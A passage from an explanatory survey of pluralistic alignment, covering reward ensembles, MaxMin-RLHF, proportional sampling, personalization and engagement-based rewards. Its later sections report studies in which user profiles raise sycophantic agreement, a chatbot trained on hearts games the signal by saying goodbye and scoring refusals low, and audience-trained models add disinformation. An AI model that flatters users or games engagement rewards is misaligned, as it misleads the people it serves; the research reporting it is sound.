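A range of scores for each output doesn't record that the readers who like D more than S are the same ones who like it more than F. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep that connection by training several complete reward functions, each of which scores every output according to one consistent taste. Each function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. For any pair, each function votes for the output it scores higher, and the predicted share of people who prefer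 $y_1$ is the total weight of the functions that vote for it:

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this share and the true share averages at most $\varepsilon$ over prompts and pairs of answers.

Two functions are enough to predict every vote on the toasts exactly, which the Bradley-Terry model couldn't do. One has a weight of 0.4 and ranks D above S above F, and the other has a weight of 0.6 and ranks S above F above D. Calibration depends only on how well the functions predict the votes, so the first function could score D one point or a thousand points above S and be equally well calibrated. Averaging the functions' scores therefore wouldn't reveal average utility.

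The votes don't always show what the true camps are either. Suppose readers split evenly on every pair of toasts. Half might rank D above S above F and the other half the reverse, making S everyone's second choice. Or half could rank S above D above F and the other half the reverse, making D everyone's second choice. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases, and aim for any ensemble that matches the votes.

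A good ensemble can be small. If a developer could draw $k$ people at random and weight their true reward functions equally, the average squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 functions the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. The proof shows only that such an ensemble exists. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the developer knows every vote share exactly.

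An ensemble that matches the votes might still contain extreme reward functions. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a function's ranking of a randomly chosen pair differs from that of a randomly chosen person. They call the function an outlier if this rate exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest rate any function could achieve by more than $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They prove that, for $\beta$ of at least 2, outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight. If a developer removes them, the remaining ensemble is $(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\beta-1})^2$-calibrated.

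This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the majority on a typical pair has 63% of the votes, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, an outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, which is impossible. With $\beta = 2$, the theorem allows outliers to hold all the weight. The bound is more informative for populations that mostly agree, but removing outliers there may exclude people who have a great deal at stake. If every comparison concerned the Pell Grant, a function representing the low-income 20% of students would disagree with users 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the majority's function, so a developer who removed outliers at $\beta = 3$ would remove the students' function.

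Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time. They train the first to match the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and then readjust all the weights. On MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, ensembles of two to four functions matched the votes on new prompts better than any single function that assigns the whole vote to one response could. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

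That benchmark is easy to beat when opinion is divided. On a 60–40 pair, the best single vote has a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicted 60% would have an error of zero. Even two exactly opposite functions with equal weights, which would predict 50% for every pair, would beat the best single vote wherever the majority is smaller than 75%.

The trained functions weren't simple opposites, though. When the researchers had each function rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed noticeably, and least for the Reddit summaries. For a question about how long capitalism will take to fail, one function's top-ranked answer stressed how well capitalism adapts, and another's described how it might collapse. All the top-ranked answers were cautious, so these functions may differ much less than readers of toast D do.

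### Two camps or a hard judgment

People also split over outputs they find hard to judge. Suppose toast G is a long joke about accounting rules. The same reader might value it at 2 on one reading and 7 on the next, and these values form a bell curve with a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 3.4. Like D, G wins 40% of its comparisons with S. A developer might want to protect D for its enthusiasts, but no reader is consistently enthusiastic about G.

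| Design | What it can show for D | What it can show for G |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A score below S | A score below S |
| Mean and variance | A wide range | A wide range |
| Categorical | Two peaks | One broad hump |
| Ensemble | Reward functions that disagree | Reward functions that disagree |

The mean-and-variance model treats D and G alike by design, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count both differences in taste and errors of judgment as hidden context. Direct ratings wouldn't help if the model kept only their mean and variance. If half of a group rates an answer 2 and half rates it 4, the mean is 3 and the variance is 1. The mean and variance are the same if 60% rate it 3 and 10% each rate it 1, 2, 4 and 5. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) makes the same objection to variance and proposes an index that reaches its maximum of 1 only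 when half the ratings are at the low end and half are at the high end.

Comparisons contain some information about the shape of a range. G beats F 52% of the time because some readings put G between F and S, while D beats F only 40% of the time because no reader puts D there. If annotators compared an output with many uncontroversial ones of different quality, a categorical model could learn whether the output's range has two peaks or one hump, though not how far apart the peaks are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets a wide range as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement among annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that its predicted ranges more often have several peaks when human raters disagree more.

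Such peaks are hard to check for individual answers because datasets like HelpSteer2 have so few raters for each one. If four people each picked a rating from 1 to 5 at random, 36% of answers would get both low and high ratings and no 3s.

The rule about peaks can also be wrong in both directions even when the exact shape of the distribution is known. If people's taste for irreverence varies gradually, reactions to a toast can form one broad peak even though every reader has a firm opinion. An ambiguous request can produce two peaks among people who would agree if they knew what the user meant.

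Ensembles are more likely to represent uncertainty as firm preference. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference about every pair, so when readers are guessing about G, the ensemble represents the split as a disagreement between people with consistent tastes. Testing the ensemble on new prompts is a partial check, since a function that has learned a real taste for irreverence should help to predict votes on other toasts. But if everyone is guessing about those toasts too, two opposed functions will still correctly predict an even split.

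Two linked answers from the same reader would help tell D from G. Someone who chose D over S once will almost certainly do so again, while someone who chose G over S still has only a 40% chance of choosing it again. None of the anonymous methods described here uses that information.

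## Choosing what to output when people disagree

Even if a developer could perfectly predict readers' reactions, including that 40 readers value D at 10 and 60 value it at 3, the chatbot would still need a rule for choosing a toast. How readers will react is a factual question, and more data can improve the predictions. Choosing between outputs that please different people also requires a judgment about whose gains and losses matter most.

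### One toast for everybody

A developer could apply any of six common rules to the readers' values. S beats F under all of them, so the table leaves out F and includes the cruel toast, H. Sixty readers value H at 6, and the other 40 value it at 0.

| Rule | D | S | H | D or S? | S or H? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 5.8 | 5 | 3.6 | D | S |
| High quantile (75th percentile) | 10 | 5 | 6 | D | H |
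| Median | 3 | 5 | 6 | S | H |
| Low quantile (25th percentile) | 3 | 5 | 0 | S | S |
| Worst-off reader | 3 | 5 | 0 | S | S |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 4.86 | 5 | 0 | S | S |

Average utility counts a point equally whoever gets it, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for many. A high quantile scores an output by how much its admirers like it, which makes sense for a list of drafts where people can skip the ones they dislike. The median uses the score of the reader in the middle. A low quantile is a cautious rule based on people who would be unhappy with an output, but it allows a few objectors. Siththaranjan and colleagues used one to reduce harmful answers. The worst-off rule allows no objectors, on the egalitarian view that an output has to be acceptable to whoever does worst from it. Nash welfare counts proportional gains, so raising one reader from 2 to 4 is worth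 as much as raising another from 5 to 10.

Only average utility accepts D and rejects H. The high quantile accepts both because it ignores everyone who dislikes an output. It also ignores the people who love it if there are too few of them. If only 20 readers loved D, its 75th percentile would be 3, even if those 20 valued it at 1,000.

The rules also need different comparisons between people. Average utility depends on how large a point on one reader's scale is compared with a point on another's. Nash welfare doesn't, because multiplying all of one reader's values by ten changes the result for D and S by the same factor. But it does depend on where zero is on the scale. Adding two points to every value would put D ahead of S by 7.10 to 7. For the worst-off rule, we only need to know that one reader's 3 is lower than another's 5, not how much lower.

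### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off rule to groups of annotators. Their method starts with one reward model for each of a chosen number of groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its members' comparisons, and repeats until the groups settle. When it tunes the chatbot, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and tries to raise that group's reward. If $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$, the objective is

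$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted movie reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review can satisfy both groups because these preferences are compatible, but no single toast can satisfy people who disagree about irreverence.

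A larger test used a seven-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the tuned chatbots with the starting model on 50 prompts, using three pairs of groups. By the minority's standards, the chatbot given ordinary training on the ten-to-one mix beat the starting model 45% to 46% of the time. The MaxMin chatbot beat it 56% to 60% of the time, with little change for the majority. But MaxMin's reward models learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare MaxMin with ordinary training on an even mix, which won 52% to 54% of the time. The method itself therefore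 accounts for perhaps 2 to 8 points, and with so few prompts, some of that could be luck.

MaxMin also has to compare rewards between groups, but a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so which group has the lowest reward depends on the convention chosen. Even with a proper common scale, MaxMin would choose S over D, because the enthusiasts get 5 from S while their opponents get only 3 from D. The rule protects minorities who would otherwise do badly, such as the students who need to know about the Pell Grant, but it doesn't help a minority that would do well enough anyway and be delighted by a different output.

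Later work looked for methods that need less compute. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes too much compute. It proposes combining preferences in a separate step after training.

### Writing D some of the time

A chatbot could write toast D 40% of the time and toast S 60% of the time instead of always writing one of them, like the earlier lottery that follows a randomly chosen reader. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, find both approaches unsatisfactory when 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people unhappy all the time, while sampling in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

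One clear advantage of sampling is stability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, both RLHF and Nash learning always produce whichever of two outputs has more support, even if the margin is tiny, so a tiny shift in opinion can change every answer. They propose sampling each output with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first.

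Anonymous comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do put a ceiling on it. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ prefers it to each alternative, so their share can't exceed $y$'s worst result in any head-to-head vote. The method sets the probabilities in proportion to these ceilings:

$$c(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{c(y)}{\sum_z c(z)}$$

For the toasts, the ceilings are 0.4 for D, 0.6 for S and 0 for F, so the method finds the exact 40–60 split. It is less reliable when the candidates include near-copies. If there are three more versions of D, and readers have no preference among the four, each of the four has a ceiling of 0.4. The chatbot would then write one of the irreverent toasts 73% of the time, although only 40% of readers want one.

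Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films recommended by RLHF and Nash learning to a random film 77% to 78% of the time, but these methods never recommended some films that had supporters. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time, but even the film most underrepresented relative to its support was recommended, on average, 49% as often as its share of supporters would warrant. Developers can choose a compromise between recommending widely preferred outputs and representing every group, but no method can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose an output that beats each of the others by majority vote.

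Results were weaker for a language model answering questions about favourite colours. The model gave the least represented colour only 9% of its fair share, and its win rate was 62%, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization. Proportional sampling also doesn't account for intensity, since a reader who slightly prefers D counts the same as one who loves it.

### A different toast for each reader

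If the chatbot gives D to the 40 enthusiasts and S to everyone else, average utility rises to 7. Showing each reader both toasts and letting them choose gives the same result, minus the effort of reading two. Much of the apparent conflict between the readers therefore comes from giving them all the same toast.

This solution also avoids comparing people's scales, because every reader gets whichever of the two toasts they prefer. The developer only needs to know each reader's choice, which is ordinal information. Intensity still matters when one person's preferences compete, for example if training a chatbot to write wittier toasts makes its medical answers less accurate.

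The practical difficulty is learning each person's taste from a few choices. Barreto and colleagues use a linear model like those described earlier, in which people share a set of features but weigh them differently:

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_{k} a_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ measures how much of feature $k$ an answer has, and $a_{h,k}$ is how much person $h$ likes that feature. The network learns the features from many people's comparisons, each of which must be labelled with an anonymous ID for the person who made it. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights $a_{h,k}$ are learned, which is a simple logistic regression. The analysis favours collecting a few comparisons from many people, because even unlimited data from a small group doesn't reveal how everyone else differs.

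The model was trained on about 61,000 pairs of answers and tested on 500 simulated users it hadn't seen. After ten comparisons from a user, it predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. With 30 comparisons, the model also chose better answers from up to 40 candidates than a standard reward model did.

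However, each simulated user either liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total score. Real preferences are probably less tidy, and the method assumes the same kind of weighted sum that generated the data. In a second test, which used existing reward models as the users, the method matched or beat the standard one in most cases.

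Tests closer to real use suggest the problem is still hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict people's ratings of personalized answers, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, which isn't surprising when they are judging an answer meant for someone else. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76% accuracy in any domain.

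### Describing the user to a reward model

A developer can give a reward model a written profile of a user instead of having it learn the user's taste from their choices. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The study combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of stylistic tastes to create 288 imaginary users. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 questions, and the answers differed in style and in the values they expressed. Two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges then had to choose the answer a given user would prefer, across 165,888 pairs.

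The best model chose correctly in just under 75% of pairs when given a user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with those statements. The gap still shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile.

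When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A religious user who likes brief answers might therefore get a brief secular one. Without a user profile, the models tended to favour secular answers, and most favoured long ones.

People may also need help working out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a language model to interview each person. The person comments on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and the system guesses which features matter to them and suggests others they might consider. After they respond, it asks about the example for which its judgement is most uncertain. A language model then uses the whole conversation as instructions for judging new behaviour on that person's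 behalf.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a simple game was behaving respectfully. Together they used 12 criteria. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others weighed seven considerations. The interview method predicted their judgments with 68% accuracy (adjusted for unequal numbers of each verdict), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. A small neural network trained separately on 30 examples from each person also reached 59%, while one trained on everyone's examples together did no better than chance.

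In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The interview again raised accuracy, from 53% to 65%, but people agreed with each other more than in the first study, and the pooled network reached 77%. Separate networks reached 79% when they were given the facts of each dilemma as numbers, but only 67% when they learned from images. Individual reward models are therefore most useful when people really differ, and pooling works better when they mostly agree and the task takes a lot of data to learn.

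The interviews took about 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is a long time to spend before writing a toast. They also changed what some participants thought respect meant. This may have helped those participants clarify their values, but it means the system partly shaped the preferences it was supposed to learn.

### Answers that present several views

A chatbot with no information about a reader can still offer both toasts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers instead of blending them, since a single mildly irreverent toast might please neither group.

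In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. They grouped participants with similar opinions and counted a group as covered if its rating of an answer was at least 4. On average, each model covered between 35% and 41% of the groups. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that models with higher coverage tended to be less politically neutral, so a safe, centrist answer can leave many people feeling unrepresented.

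Measuring coverage by whether an answer represents an individual often favours answers that take one side over those that present several, according to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). Counting viewpoints instead lets a model raise its score by adding views that hardly anyone holds or can defend. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking that people support the views or consider them defensible, though someone still has to decide which views qualify.

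Developers may already be moving models in this direction without intending to. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment training came from removing poor answers and combining information that the original model had spread across several. Two answers may look alike because each now includes more information. This helps someone asking about tax policy, but it doesn't help someone who wants a toast, because putting five different jokes into one toast would make it worse.

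Distributional alignment keeps the views separate and tries to make a model give each answer as often as people do. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to match how Americans answered opinion surveys. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average distance between its distribution of answers and the survey's from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Training on one topic also improved the match on almost every other topic. For example, training on questions about COVID improved the match on questions about trust in institutions.

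The training had side effects. The survey model did worse on a test of general knowledge. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* did better on that test, but it cut short about a third of its stories and told jokes without punchlines. These results come from one small model, so larger ones may have fewer of these problems. Distributional alignment is useful for predicting survey results, but someone who asks for a toast wants one that suits them rather than one picked at random from what the public likes.

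### When people have to share an output

A retirement toast is spoken once, to the whole room, so the guests can't each hear the version they like best. A public announcement or an encyclopedia article is also the same for everyone. For these outputs, a developer still has to choose a rule, such as maximizing average utility or maximizing the utility of the worst-off person.

Every chatbot also needs a default for users it has no information about. Many users will never write a profile or rate 30 pairs of answers, so the default determines which answers they get.

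On disputed facts, a user's preferences shouldn't affect what the chatbot presents as true. It can explain a vaccine's risks warmly to one person and bluntly to another, but it should describe the same risks to both. If experts disagree, it should weight each view by the evidence for it.

Personalization also doesn't prevent harm to third parties. If the chatbot gave H to the 60 readers who enjoy it and S to the other 40, every reader would be satisfied, but a colleague mocked in the toast could still be hurt if someone passed it on. A method that counts only recipients' reactions will miss that harm.

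### The risk of reinforcing people's views

Personalized answers could please nearly everyone and still have the polarizing effect described earlier.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether giving models a user's profile leads to more inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular imaginary user, and had 14 models answer them with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. They counted an answer as inappropriate if it went along with a claim that called for correction or qualification. Adding the profile raised the rate of such answers by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

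Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect came from matching the user, not just from adding text. The effect weakened to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the users were imaginary and the messages invited agreement, these figures measure how sensitive models are to profiles, not how often they flatter people in ordinary use.

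Other studies have mostly found similar effects. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles generally made models more agreeable. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was bad at building profiles. In *PersistBench* (2026), models repeated biases from stored memories even when the question didn't ask for the user's point of view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when given the user's beliefs. A profile can therefore undo some of the benefit of training a model to present several views.

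There is less evidence about how personalization affects people. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which personalized models increased selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that fits one's existing beliefs. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that echo chambers could form around individual users, because personalization may make a model more persuasive and more willing to adopt the user's position. Increased agreement during one conversation doesn't establish that echo chambers form over months.

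Most proposals for limiting the risk separate a user's tastes from the user's claims. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) recommends adapting to preferences without endorsing beliefs, and never treating positive feedback as evidence that an answer is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. For political discussions, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends acknowledging the user's views and introducing others where appropriate. Ghate and colleagues add that users should consent to profiling and be able to inspect and delete their profiles, since a system that can adapt to someone's values could also be used to manipulate that person.

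A chatbot that followed this advice could remember that a reader likes irreverent toasts and ignore that reader's politics when answering a question about vaccines. The advice would be harder to apply to a request for a political joke, where the reader's taste and beliefs are difficult to separate.

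## What happens when strong reactions are rewarded

Developers can't observe how much someone values an answer, but they can easily count hearts, angry faces and furious replies. If they reward these reactions as a measure of intensity, a chatbot may learn to write whatever provokes them. Personalized answers can reinforce people's views without provoking anyone, but enough provocation may push people's attitudes further apart. Social media companies have ranked posts by people's reactions for years, so their experience is the nearest thing to a large-scale test.

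### Counting reactions to the toasts

Suppose a website shows the toasts to the 100 readers, who react only when they feel strongly. They give a heart to any toast they value at 9 or more and an angry face to any toast they value at 1 or less.

| Toast | Hearts | Angry faces | All reactions | Hearts minus angry faces | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (irreverent) | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 5.8 |
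| S (conventional) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| H (cruel) | 0 | 40 | 40 | −40 | 3.6 |

A site that counts every reaction as a sign of interest ranks H level with D and above S. A site that subtracts the angry faces ranks the toasts in the same order as average utility. H therefore ranks high only when the site ignores whether a reaction is good or bad. Even subtraction tracks average utility only roughly, because readers who mildly dislike a toast don't react to it. If the 60 readers who don't care for D valued it at 1.5 instead of 3, its average would fall to 4.9, just below that of S, but it would get the same reactions.

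Facebook once ranked posts by something close to the "all reactions" column. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021, from leaked company documents, that starting in 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The company lowered the weight on anger in stages and set it to zero in 2020. Giving anger zero weight when scoring the toasts would produce the "hearts" column. Anger would no longer raise H's score, but the 40 people H hurts would affect that score no more than if they had scrolled past.

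### What people engage with and what they say they want

Divisive posts may attract reactions simply because people value them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* links posts about political opponents to higher engagement, but warns that its results are correlational. People who enjoy angry posts may choose to follow angry accounts, in which case the ranking algorithm is only showing them what they chose to see.

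In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by comparing two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user in February 2023, and the other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a post for two minutes. Users saw all the posts in random order, answered questions about each one, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

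| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political posts | −0.18 |

The algorithm therefore showed people more anger and hostility than they had chosen by following accounts. Users wanted the posts it selected slightly more overall, but they wanted the political ones less. In Twitter's own tests, the same algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to which political posts people say they want.

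Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly 20 posts by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them, didn't, or were indifferent. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping posts from the other side, including attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently want some hostility even when they stop to think about it, as long as it is aimed at the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

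The reordering used a small pool of posts, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already chosen. It also relied on a question with only three possible answers, so it didn't record how strongly anyone wanted a post. The experiment supports asking people what they want instead of watching what they do, but it doesn't test whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one.

Replies seem to be an especially poor indicator of what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. Users' values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm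 amplified.

Users' likes and reposts matched their values better than their replies did. The correlation for likes was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, while for replies it was −0.07 and 0.06, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring a user more posts like it.

That explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues didn't test it experimentally. They had only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagements, which would mean about 65 replies. A repeat of the main study again found that the algorithm amplified values at odds with Democrats' own, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

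### Do attitudes move apart?

There is fairly strong evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier posts, but less evidence that those posts have a lasting polarizing effect. Most researchers look for affective polarization, in which people feel warmly about their own party and coldly about the other. Users in Milli and colleagues' study felt a little worse about the other side immediately after reading posts the algorithm selected, but that feeling may not last.

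During the 2020 American election, Meta and a group of academics replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the sites less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that switching an algorithm off may come too late, because the chronological feed will keep showing posts from any accounts the algorithm has already led someone to follow.

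In the summer of 2023, researchers assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. These people also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it.

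Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarization, so an algorithm can evidently change what people think without making supporters of the two parties dislike each other more. On one question, about the criminal investigations into Trump, the shift in views seemed strongest among his committed supporters, so people may have moved further apart on that issue.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). They moved these posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of them came to feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

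Rewarding strong reactions can also do harm without changing anyone's opinions. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 politically affiliated users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own ranking algorithms. An engagement-based feed made people worse at judging social norms, possibly because people who see mostly fights conclude that most people are fighting. A chronological feed and a more diverse one showed users less contentious posts and were still pleasant to use.

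### Training chatbots on hearts

Unlike a social media algorithm, which can only choose among posts that people have written, a language model can write new text to suit whatever reward it receives. It may therefore provoke reactions in ways that no user has thought of.

Meta tested this on its own chatbot, where users can send a heart in response to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose hearts partly because users who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated strongly with the change in hearts from real users (0.95).

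They then trained three chatbots on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The three differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

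The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The chatbot gained them by becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. It also learned that people often send a heart as they leave. The chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the heaviest weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. In another conversation, a user said hello and got a reply that it had been nice chatting.

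More seriously, the reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate for the low scores.

This did not make the chatbot divisive in any obvious way. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where warmth is an easy way to please. A system trained to elicit enthusiasm may therefore produce something closer to warm, generic text than to toast D. Hearts also can't distinguish dislike from mild approval, because users who hated an answer and users who found it adequate both left "no heart."

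### Making news articles more engaging

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) studied the same problem in 13,508 *New York Times* articles. A language model rated how engaging and how politically slanted each article was, and the researchers checked about 1,000 of the ratings against people's. The more engaging articles tended to be more slanted, even among articles on similar topics. When the researchers asked a language model to make articles more engaging, the rewrites were also more slanted. Asking for less engaging versions had the opposite effect.

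Direct preference optimization for engagement alone also increased slant. Cheng and colleagues then trained a second reward for slant and combined the two objectives with adjustable weights. The resulting model made articles more engaging without significantly changing their slant. It did this mainly by changing features such as provocative language and balance, which affect slant much more than engagement. Putting more weight on neutrality generally reduced engagement somewhat.

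The result suggests that developers can make a chatbot lively without making it partisan if they measure both qualities. But Cheng and colleagues use "polarization" to mean the slant of an article, not a change in its readers' attitudes.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two versions of every sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each version.

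Trained models beat the original versions in most tests, but usually by only a few percentage points. Another language model then checked their messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
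| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most of these problems became somewhat more common, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but in the detailed results the gain is Llama's and the rise is Qwen's. Only the sales pitches had a human audience, which preferred the trained Llama's version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

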